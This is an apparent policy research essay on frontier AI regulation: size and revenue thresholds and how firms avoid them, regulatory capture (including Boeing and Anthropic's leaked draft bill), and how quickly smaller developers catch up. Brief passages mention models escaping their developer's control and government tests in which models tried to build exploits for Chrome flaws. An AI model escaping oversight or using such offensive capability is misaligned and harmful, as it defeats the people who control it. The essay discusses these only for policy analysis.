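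In the version of the model with flexible wages, the exempt firms' profits rose by about 7 percent, because the rules reduced demand for workers and so lowered wages for everyone, while only the larger firms had to comply. Large firms' profits fell by more than 1 percent. This supports part of the worry about undercutting, since the exemption shifted business towards exempt firms, but it doesn't show whether their products were worse.

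A firm might also avoid the rules by splitting in two. That can't be the main explanation for the French pattern, because independent firms with no parent or subsidiaries show the same sharp drop at 50 workers. But the drop is less pronounced when workers are counted across each corporate group, so some groups may well have split.

### American companies just under $75 million

Small American companies also had to keep their public float below $75 million to remain exempt from an auditor's check of their internal controls. The SEC looks at the float on one day each year, at the end of a company's second financial quarter.

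Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared exempt companies with somewhat larger ones that already had to comply, using 6,946 yearly observations from before the 2002 law and after the SEC's first postponement. Relative to the earlier period, the exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely than the others to stay below $75 million. They invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter when the SEC would check their float, which may have lowered their share prices and helped them stay exempt.

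Dharmapala used a much larger dataset, about 161,000 yearly filings from 1993 to 2015. He estimated that without the rule, 1,334 observations after 2002 would have fallen between $66 million and $75 million. The actual number was 257 higher, an excess of 19 percent. He found no bunching before 2003. Many of the extra companies were at $69 million to $71 million instead of just below $75 million, probably to leave room for an unexpected rise in their share price. The bunching was strongest in the early years, when the audit was also most expensive, though the later samples are too small for firm conclusions.

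So companies clustered below the threshold. For firms of this size, the auditor's approval seems to have been worth less than it cost, which is evidence against the worry that exempt firms will be shut out. But managers might have avoided the audit for selfish reasons, since weak controls make it easier to benefit at shareholders' expense. Gao and colleagues did not try to separate the two motives, but Dharmapala excluded the companies whose managers were probably most tempted to do this and still found clustering.

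Shareholders seem to have agreed with the managers. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies above and below the size threshold. Some had adjusted their float to escape the rule, so he used their floats from 2002, before they had a reason to adjust them. He found that the section as a whole, including managers' own assessments, led companies to report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but reduced the market value of small firms.

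Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million for American listed companies. They found companies bunching below each threshold, but only in the years when it triggered extra duties. They estimate that the largest companies that shrank to get below the $75 million threshold would otherwise have had a float of about $95 million. For the $700 million threshold, the figure is $838 million. In the published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), the cost of complying is 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the market value of companies near each threshold.

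These companies reduced their float mostly by paying out cash and borrowing to replace it. Ewens and colleagues found no cut in investment, which conflicts with Gao and colleagues' result. The comparison by Ewens and colleagues is probably more reliable because it uses only companies very close to each threshold. However, Dharmapala found some preliminary evidence of lower investment among companies that repeatedly reported a float just under $75 million, so the question is still open.

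The harm done by avoiding a threshold also depends on what the law measures. A listed company can reduce its public float through financial changes without changing how it operates. A French manufacturer that wants to stay at 49 workers has fewer harmless options. It can ask employees to work longer, and hours per worker were about 3.6 percent higher near the threshold, but beyond that it has to stop hiring.

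### When the rules cover everyone

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took nearly the opposite approach. It has no general exemption for small firms, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. If exemptions were the main cause of two-tier markets, a law like this should have kept the market fairly level.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the technology vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video and other services, and often collect visitors' personal data. The researchers used software to open the homepages of more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, and recorded every vendor the browser contacted. They did this 14 times in 2018, starting just before the law became enforceable on 25 May.

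Within a week of that date, the average website had cut its vendors by 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Websites mainly dropped smaller vendors. When a website had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. In similar cases among social media vendors, websites kept Facebook 87 percent of the time.

As a result, market concentration rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171. This measure is the sum of the squares of all the vendors' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and near zero for a market of many small firms. The new figure is still very low, partly because the calculation counts all web services as one market. Among visitor-statistics vendors, where Google was already dominant, concentration rose from 4,116 to 4,355. Without Google and Facebook, concentration across the whole market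 would have fallen by 6 percent.

Websites that asked visitors for consent had a similar increase to those that didn't, so the websites themselves probably caused the change. They may have thought a big vendor offered a better service or was less likely to get them into legal trouble. Johnson and colleagues can't say which reason mattered more.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the level of concentration had both returned to their starting levels, except in advertising, where websites still used 6 percent fewer vendors and concentration was 6 percent higher. The recovery is hard to interpret because the researchers had only one set of observations from before the law took effect and no unaffected group of websites for comparison, and vendor use had been growing for years. Regulators also issued no major fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided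 that their smaller vendors were safe to use after all.

The study suggests that small suppliers can lose customers who are worried about their own liability, even when the law treats small and large suppliers alike. A law that made hospitals liable for the models they buy could similarly push them towards the biggest developers, whether or not smaller developers had to pass an audit. However, the study doesn't compare a universal rule with one that exempts small firms.

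### Which AI thresholds could a developer avoid?

A company that trains models with 10^27 FLOP and earns billions of dollars can't get below a $500 million revenue threshold without giving up most of its business. Avoidance is realistic mainly for firms close to a threshold, and the method depends on whether the threshold is based on compute or revenue.

| Threshold | How a developer might avoid it | What makes that difficult |
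|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Stop a training run early, or adapt a model that someone else trained | A shorter run usually produces a weaker model |
| Revenue | Let another company sell the model | The developer has to share the profits, and the law may count both companies |
| Research spending | Move the spending to a subsidiary or partner | Computing on this scale leaves large bills |
| Tested capability | Test carelessly | An independent evaluator can repeat the test |

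Splitting a company doesn't change what its model can do or the size of a single training run, so it doesn't help a developer avoid thresholds based on either. It is most useful for avoiding revenue and spending thresholds, particularly where a law's heavier duties apply only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

Suppose one company trains a model at 10^27 FLOP and licenses it for $100 million a year to another company, which sells $3 billion of access to it. Neither company meets both the compute and revenue thresholds, because the first has too little revenue and the second has never trained a model. California's SB 53 covers this arrangement if the two companies are under common control, since it adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's. But if the seller were an independent partner with an exclusive contract, the developer would have only the lighter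 duties that apply at any revenue. A spending condition like Anthropic's would probably still cover the developer, since training such models is so expensive.

Most companies that license a model aren't trying to evade safety rules. A forty-person software firm, for example, adapts someone else's model because it could never afford to train its own. The duty to test the original model should stay with whoever trained it. This arrangement becomes a problem when the original developer is beyond the law's reach, or when the firm that adapts the model removes its safeguards.

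Keeping revenue low on purpose is less attractive in AI than the worked example might suggest, because investors who have put billions of dollars into a laboratory want it to sell things. A more plausible case is a large software company with a sideline in AI. If the law counted only AI revenue, the company could bundle its AI tools into an existing subscription and attribute most of the price to the rest of the product.

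A study like the French one would be very hard to run on AI developers. California's law has applied for less than a year, and very few known models are near its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Even if five developers stopped just short of it, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether they were avoiding the law or had run out of money. A regulator would learn more by requiring any developer that passes half the threshold to report its compute and explain why it stopped.

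There is also little evidence about what buyers demand. In response to start-ups' complaints about revenue thresholds, Frazier concludes that legislators should pay less attention to the wording of any one bill and more to what AI companies experience. A government could find this out fairly easily by asking a few hundred smaller developers how often customers or insurers had requested an outside audit in the past year, what it cost, and whether they had lost a sale without one.

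Deployers can avoid a threshold's duties without limiting their headcount. Colorado's original AI Act exempted deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees from several duties, almost the same threshold as in France. But a clinic with 49 staff is unlikely to leave a nursing post empty to avoid an impact assessment. It could instead stop using the AI tool, or its staff could keep using a general chatbot without telling anyone, which would leave the clinic further from any safety standard than an exemption would.

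### Making the line less abrupt

Phasing in duties as revenue grows would reduce the incentive to stay small. In the earlier example, crossing $500 million in revenue cost a developer $6 million a year. If the developer at first needed an audit only every three years, and this cut the average annual cost to $2 million, it would break even with $20 million of extra revenue instead of $60 million. Yearly audits could begin at $2 billion, where the additional $4 million would be 0.2 percent of revenue.

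Phasing in requirements works for audits and paperwork, which a regulator can require more or less often, but not for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can't usefully run a third of that test, and the model is just as dangerous in the first year as in the third. Whether a developer has to run such a test should depend on the model's likely abilities, and developers that can't afford it should get help with the cost.

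Lawmakers can address firms that split to stay below a threshold by counting revenue and spending across a whole corporate group. This is worth doing even if few firms would try to split, but it is hard to decide where a group ends. If a technology giant owns 30 percent of a start-up with twenty staff, counting them together could impose the heaviest duties on the start-up. Counting only companies under common control would miss an independent partner with an exclusive contract. A better rule for that case might count all revenue made from a model under exclusive licences, whichever company receives it.

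Grace periods help a firm that crosses a size threshold briefly or by accident. Under one former SEC rule, a small company kept its lighter reporting duties until it had been above $25 million in revenue or public float for two years in a row, so it had no reason to refuse a good contract that would put it over the threshold for a single year. But two years would be far too long for AI, because a developer whose revenue triples each year would go from $500 million to $4.5 billion before its new duties began. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives a newly qualifying large developer 90 days to publish its framework, which seems much more sensible.

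The rules for leaving a tier also affect behaviour. Until December 2005, a company that had crossed the $75 million line could leave the stricter category only if its revenue and public float both stayed below $25 million for two years. This stopped companies from moving back and forth, but it also gave managers a strong reason never to cross the line, because a single good year could bring lasting costs. An AI law could let a developer leave the financial tier soon after its revenue falls, provided that the duties attached to a dangerous model last as long as people can use it.

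None of this would help a smaller developer whose customers want proof of safety. A regulator could let such developers volunteer for the frontier developers' audit and receive the same certificate. Some would probably do so, as some exempt American companies did with the internal controls audit. But once enough firms have the certificate, buyers may treat its absence as a warning, making the audit compulsory in practice for firms that can't afford it. A narrower audit would reduce that risk. The forty-person software firm could give the hospital the original developer's report and an independent check of its own changes, which would cost far less than a full evaluation.

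## Could the leading developers capture a regulator that begins with them?

Leading developers would have unusually good opportunities to capture a regulator that begins with them, steering it towards their interests and away from the public's. It would deal with only five to ten companies, which know more about AI models than it does and employ many of its potential recruits. If it later extended its standards, smaller developers would have to pass tests that those companies had helped to write. But the companies are more likely to keep the tests weak, or to block a later stage, than to make them harsh enough to shut out rivals. So far, most accusations of capture in AI policy show only that a company would benefit from a rule.

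### How companies can gain from regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People have linked the idea of "regulatory capture" with his article ever since, although he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

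Stigler argued that a politically powerful industry would want rules rather than cash from the government because new firms would enter the industry to share the cash, whereas a rule can keep them out. His example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

He also expected industries to use regulation against substitutes for their products and in favour of complements, the goods people buy alongside them. Butter producers, for example, would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread. For a frontier developer, a smaller developer's competing model is a substitute, while the hospitals and software firms that pay to use the frontier model are complements. If Stigler is right, frontier developers should want strict standards for smaller developers but not for deployers. Amodei's concern that regulators will slow down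 the applications of AI fits this prediction, but Anthropic's proposal to exempt most start-ups does not.

Stigler's own figures show that large companies don't always benefit most from regulation. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 percent. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than in an unregulated market. The exemptions for start-ups in almost every frontier AI bill suggest that this is still true.

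*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule lets it raise its price by more than its average cost rises. Suppose a required safety test costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 50 cents per customer for a developer with 10 million customers and $50 per customer for one with 100,000. If small developers close or raise their prices, and the large one can then charge each customer $2 more a year without losing any, it takes in an extra $20 million a year and spends $5 million on the test.

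Some standards cost the dominant firm almost nothing to meet. Suppose a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. A company that runs its models on its own servers can already do this. A developer of open-weight models can't, because other people hold copies, so the law would shut it out of the market. But the law would also have an obvious safety purpose, so nobody could tell from its effects alone whether its supporters wanted to improve safety or exclude competitors.

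A rule can also be worth having even if it favours large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval, where established companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

### Why starting at the frontier matters

A company can use regulation to raise its rivals' costs only if those rivals have to comply. In the first stage of a frontier-first law, the large developer would pay the $5 million and the small one would pay nothing. A company that mainly wanted to burden small competitors would do better to ask for a universal rule.

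The first stage could still help one frontier developer against another. If a law copies what one company already does, that company has little to change, while its closest competitors may have to hire new teams. Dave Karpf (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he says the company wants the government to require the testing and auditing that the company has already adopted.

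Frontier developers' interests could also change once they have paid to comply. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist Kip Viscusi, who said that large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust in factories after meeting them, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support might explain the limits' survival just as well. The AI companies that complied first might likewise become the strongest supporters of extending the duties to smaller developers, for good or bad reasons.

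By the time the standards extend to everyone else, the frontier developers would have had years to influence the tests. Suppose a new agency asks five of them how to find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon. They recommend the method they already use, which takes thirty virologists three months. The agency has no other method to compare it with, so it writes that method into the standard. Four years later, a smaller developer has to spend $2 million on the same test, although a $100,000 version might have caught nearly as much. This could happen without any of the five intending it. They might also have recommended a test that all their models were sure to pass, and the agency would then have extended a useless test to everyone.

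#### Information and staff

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated and the industry knows more than its regulator. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Moritz von Knebel, in a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, adds that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. Regulators can borrow staff from companies, but this creates conflicts of interest.

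Karpf says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that an evaluator who works in the company's offices for a fifth of its employees' pay will eventually apply for a job there. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the company, even if nobody there mentions hiring. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. A bank examiner can look for work at thousands of banks, but a specialist in frontier models may have only five or ten possible employers, and may have inspected most of them.

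Regulators may also come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the public. Moss and Carpenter call this cultural capture in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book. They also describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in very complex fields, even a regulator devoted to the public may have to rely on the industry for information. The resulting regulation may favour the industry and still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

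### Evidence of capture

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. To show it, they say, a critic must provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that others could dispute and prove wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry acted deliberately to cause the move, and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it

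Evidence that a company benefits from a regulation is not enough to show capture. In 1927, American regulators refused to expand the range of frequencies for radio broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Many scholars later called this a classic case of capture. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper pressure by the broadcasters, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

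Carpenter and Moss accept that the test may miss some real cases, because companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public. The test also needs a standard for the public interest, and Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the aims of laws that Congress has passed. That is difficult for frontier AI because Congress has not yet passed a safety law against which to judge regulators.

Capture also varies in degree. Suppose a testing regime costs $200 million a year and prevents $500 million of expected harm, for a net benefit of $300 million. If developers persuade the regulator to drop the hardest tests, and the regime then prevents only $350 million of harm at the same cost, the net benefit falls to $150 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still better off with the regime than without it. If the regime prevented only $150 million of harm, its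 costs would exceed its benefits by $50 million. This would be strong capture, and the government should replace or abolish the regime.

Stigler worried mainly about rules that keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter think companies now more often try to weaken or remove rules, which they call corrosive capture. One way to do this is to push for a weak national rule that overrides stronger state ones. A frontier developer could also lobby against the stage that would extend duties to its own customers.

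#### What experts on AI policy fear

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. The experts' main concern was that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much emphasis on some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned these channels most often:

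| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to high-status people and companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts show which channels the experts thought of, not how often companies use them or whether they work. With only 17 experts, the difference between 10 and 9 means little. Still, direct lobbying was not the most common answer, and a rule against gifts or campaign donations would do little to stop a company from deciding which dangers a new agency considers first.

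In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of what they consider capture mechanisms. Companies and governments most often justified them by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, which again suggests pressure to weaken rules. But the paper's definition of capture is broader than Carpenter and Moss's, since it includes breaking existing laws or interpreting them contentiously, so the 249 instances are not proven cases of regulators changing course.

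### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has regulated aircraft for decades and has far more staff than any AI safety agency. It still relied heavily on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

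The law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 employees doing this work. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and had increased that share to nearly nine-tenths by late 2016.

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but important parts of the FAA did not know. A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In 2021, the inspector general reported that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

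In a 2020 report, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. They also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they perceived potential undue pressure.

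A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was much less critical. It reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its certification process and that delegation was an appropriate and effective part of the system. That finding is compatible with the others, since an agency can follow its procedures without understanding what it is approving.

This case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The public interest is clear, because the law tells the FAA to ensure that aircraft are safe, and the approval of MCAS plainly departed from it. On intent, Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. But a company can deceive a regulator without capturing it, and Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate. The evidence better supports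 weak, corrosive capture in the certification of this aircraft than a claim that Boeing controlled the FAA.

Delegation was a sensible response to a real shortage of expertise, which is the most worrying part for AI. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, just as a frontier developer knows its model best. In December 2020, Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over which employees do the delegated work and by penalising supervisors who interfere with them, but it did not try to end delegation.

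### The fight over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

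Hashim found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, on two points. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves instead of obtaining a licence, and the judge would decide without deferring to the Commerce Department. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

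Developers could also pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer even under that rule. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could never have set standards for the auditors, and the draft would have overridden the main state frontier laws, so only Congress could have fixed the problem.

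Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape control. Involving a judge could also serve the public interest. ARI, which wants strict standards, had complained in August that the administration was blocking releases without stating its criteria. A company may reasonably want a court to check a government that acts this way.

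Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language because policymakers had asked to see it. He said the damage threshold came from California law. He defended a meaningful standard of proof as a guard against abuse, but agreed that it must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states could, for example, set standards for evaluators.

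Cimino had compared the court process with the one for urgent workplace dangers. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He takes the risk of abuse seriously, but would address it with a formal power that companies can quickly challenge in court.

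In December, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had made mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said his team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text himself. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that he also said he had personally drafted several possible structures for SB 1047 in 2024 and written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. After California passed SB 53, the company pushed for stronger bills in five other states. Some readers were furious that the head of an AI company was designing laws for his own industry.

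#### Were the November proposals an attempt at capture?

Amodei's November plan would put evaluators inside companies and limit the use of AI to improve AI, making it much stricter than the leaked draft. He now says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

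Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting strict rules that hurt competitors, while the safety groups that criticized the October draft accused it of wanting weak rules that would protect it from the government. These accusations are nearly opposite. A company could want both, but each accusation needs its own evidence. The same standard should apply to OpenAI, whose blueprint would also override state laws, and to the large companies that opposed SB 1047. Amodei says they all hated that bill, but he competes with them and may not be neutral.

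| Case | What the companies did | Did policy change? | Was the change against the public interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing and the FAA | Withheld information, and two employees misled the agency | Yes, for this aircraft | Yes |
| Anthropic's October draft | Wrote it and gave it to congressional offices | No | Probably, if Congress had chosen it over the FRONTIER Act |
| Anthropic's November plan | Published it and lobbied for it | No | No clear evidence that it would be |
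| OpenAI's blueprint | Published it | No | It would depend on how strong the federal law was |
| Opposition to SB 1047 | Lobbied for amendments or a veto | Yes, legislators narrowed the bill and Newsom vetoed it | Disputed |

None of the AI cases meets the full test. Anthropic's October draft is good evidence that a company tried to shape the law in its own favour, but Congress has not adopted it. The November plan would bind Anthropic and exempt most start-ups, so the claim that it is meant to crush small competitors is weak. The plan might still give Anthropic an advantage over other frontier developers because, as Karpf notes, the company had already committed to taking in evaluators.

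The campaign against SB 1047 is the only AI case in the table in which policy changed. But Newsom gave his own reason for the veto, and nobody has shown that he would have signed the bill if the companies had not campaigned against it. Anthropic and its competitors all tried to influence the bill, so a critic who describes Anthropic's lobbying as capture should say the same about the companies that wanted no law.

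### Safeguards

A legislature can guard against capture without proof that it has happened. The most important safeguard is for the government to decide what a developer must show before releasing a model. Developers can suggest methods, but a public agency should be able to reject them. The agency needs its own experts to do this, and McCarty recommends career paths and training that don't depend on the industry. Paying examiners close to what frontier developers pay would be expensive. Forty examiners at $400,000 each would cost $16 million a year, but that is small compared with the harm the tests are meant to prevent.

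An evaluator's next contract should not depend on the developer it examines. Suppose eight developers each pay $10 million a year into a fund that the agency controls. The agency assigns evaluators and pays them from the fund, so a developer that dislikes a report can't hire someone friendlier. The law should fix the size of the payment, or the developers could lobby each year to shrink it.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for this. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some industrial plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The researchers introduced the changes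 together, so they can't say which mattered most. An AI evaluation is much harder to repeat than a smoke measurement, but a second team could at least rerun a sample of the tests.

Smaller developers should help to design any test they may later have to take, because they are the most likely to notice unnecessary costs. But they may also prefer a test that is too easy to find any problems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central AI regulator could also fall under the influence of professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers or teachers. The public therefore needs its own representatives, with enough money to hire technical experts. Without such experts, a patients' group with one policy officer could do little to challenge the claims of a frontier developer's research team.

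Limits on job moves are harder to get right. A two-year ban on joining any frontier developer would weaken an examiner's incentive to please a future employer, but it would also deter good candidates who don't want to spend their whole career in government. A narrower rule could bar examiners for a year from working for a company they had inspected, and permanently from handling any case they had worked on. Because there are so few frontier developers, even the narrower rule could exclude most of an examiner's job options, which is another reason to pay examiners well.

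Letting states keep their own frontier laws can also help, because a company then has to win over several regulators instead of one. Moss and Carpenter warn that dividing power can backfire where expertise is scarce, because each agency may then depend even more on the industry. A sensible compromise might be one well-staffed federal testing centre whose results every state could use to enforce its own rules.

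Courts provide only partial protection against capture. A company can sue over an unfairly strict test, but a test that is too weak may harm no one in particular until a disaster happens, so there may be nobody with the legal right to challenge it. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, two contributors to Carpenter and Moss's book, suggest that the White House office that reviews regulations should also examine cases where an agency fails to act.

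Weak tests would be easier to spot if the agency published its reasons for choosing each test. It could disclose who proposed the test, which companies' models had already passed it, what alternatives the agency rejected and what the test would cost a developer with $5 million in revenue. It could share dangerous technical details only with independent experts who have security clearance. Smaller developers that later had to run the test could then check whether the agency had rejected a cheaper one that worked just as well.

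## When and how should standards reach smaller developers and deployers?

Testing duties should apply to smaller developers with near-frontier models within about six months of applying to frontier developers, because the best smaller developers now catch up with the frontier in three to ten months. Firms that modify models, and organisations that use them for sensitive work, can start later, with duties that match what they control. Most other deployers should never have frontier-style duties. The law should set a date for every stage and let the regulator postpone it only if it publishes its reasons.

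### How quickly others catch up

The best evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can test them freely and most come from companies that trail the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag on 3 December using an index of AI performance. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days before that date. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures change daily. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown each day since because no better open-weight model has appeared.

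Other measurements give longer lags. In mid-2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 sets of test questions, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, since developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But it may be somewhat too high, because the companies that host open-weight models for testers sometimes run them badly.

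Few of these developers are small in the ordinary sense. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model GLM-5.2, was worth about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). But its 2025 revenue was $105 million, well below the $500 million threshold for California's heavier duties.

Such companies can also stay below a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. The model scored about the same on Epoch's index as xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, which took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though that estimate is speculative. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but missed Kimi K2.5.

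### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how other developers can keep catching up without overtaking the leaders. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of any given ability falls. Training a model to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More developers can therefore afford an ability that already exists (the "access effect"), but the same money also buys a better model (the "performance effect"), which helps the biggest spenders too.

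If the cost of training a model falls by 90%, a mid-sized developer can build a $1 billion model for $100 million. But a leader that still spends $1 billion gets a model that would have cost $10 billion before. New dangers therefore tend to appear first at the companies that spend most, and then spread to others. Pilz and his co-authors see the time in between as a critical period for governments to prepare defences.

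That period is more useful for some dangers than for others. A leading developer's model can find software flaws in time for companies to fix them before weaker models can exploit them. In biology, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when an ability has little room left to improve. If a model can already give a novice all the help needed to make a weapon, a better model adds little, and other developers catch up.

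Estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold drop each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of three- to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold but describes its method as quite unreliable.

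The threefold yearly fall in the earlier examples is near the low end of these estimates. If the fall were tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.2 × 10^24 in 18 months, below every threshold for strict duties in current law. However, small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help mainly at large scale. Small developers can get around this limit by starting from another developer's open-weight model.

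### What a nine-month lag does to an 18-month wait

Suppose a law covers frontier developers from month 0 and smaller developers from month 18. In month 0, a frontier model becomes able to break into well-defended computer networks. Other developers are nine months behind, the middle of the range for private tests. In month 9, one of them releases an open-weight model with the same ability and has no duty to test it. The law doesn't apply to that developer for another nine months. In general:

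months without coverage = start of second stage − month the frontier reaches the ability − lag

If the frontier reached the ability in month 6 instead, the gap would be 18 − 6 − 9, or three months. If it reached it in month 9 or later, there would be no gap. But with a lag of only three months, an ability that appeared at the frontier in month 0 would be outside the standards for 15 months.

The second stage can't undo open-weight releases made during the gap, because nobody can take back copies that people already have. To avoid the gap, the second stage would have to begin by month 9 if the lag were nine months, or by month 3 if it were three months.

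### When test scores misstate the danger

A model can be close to the frontier in general and far behind in one dangerous skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at launch on Raschka's measure. British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser and asked it to build attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

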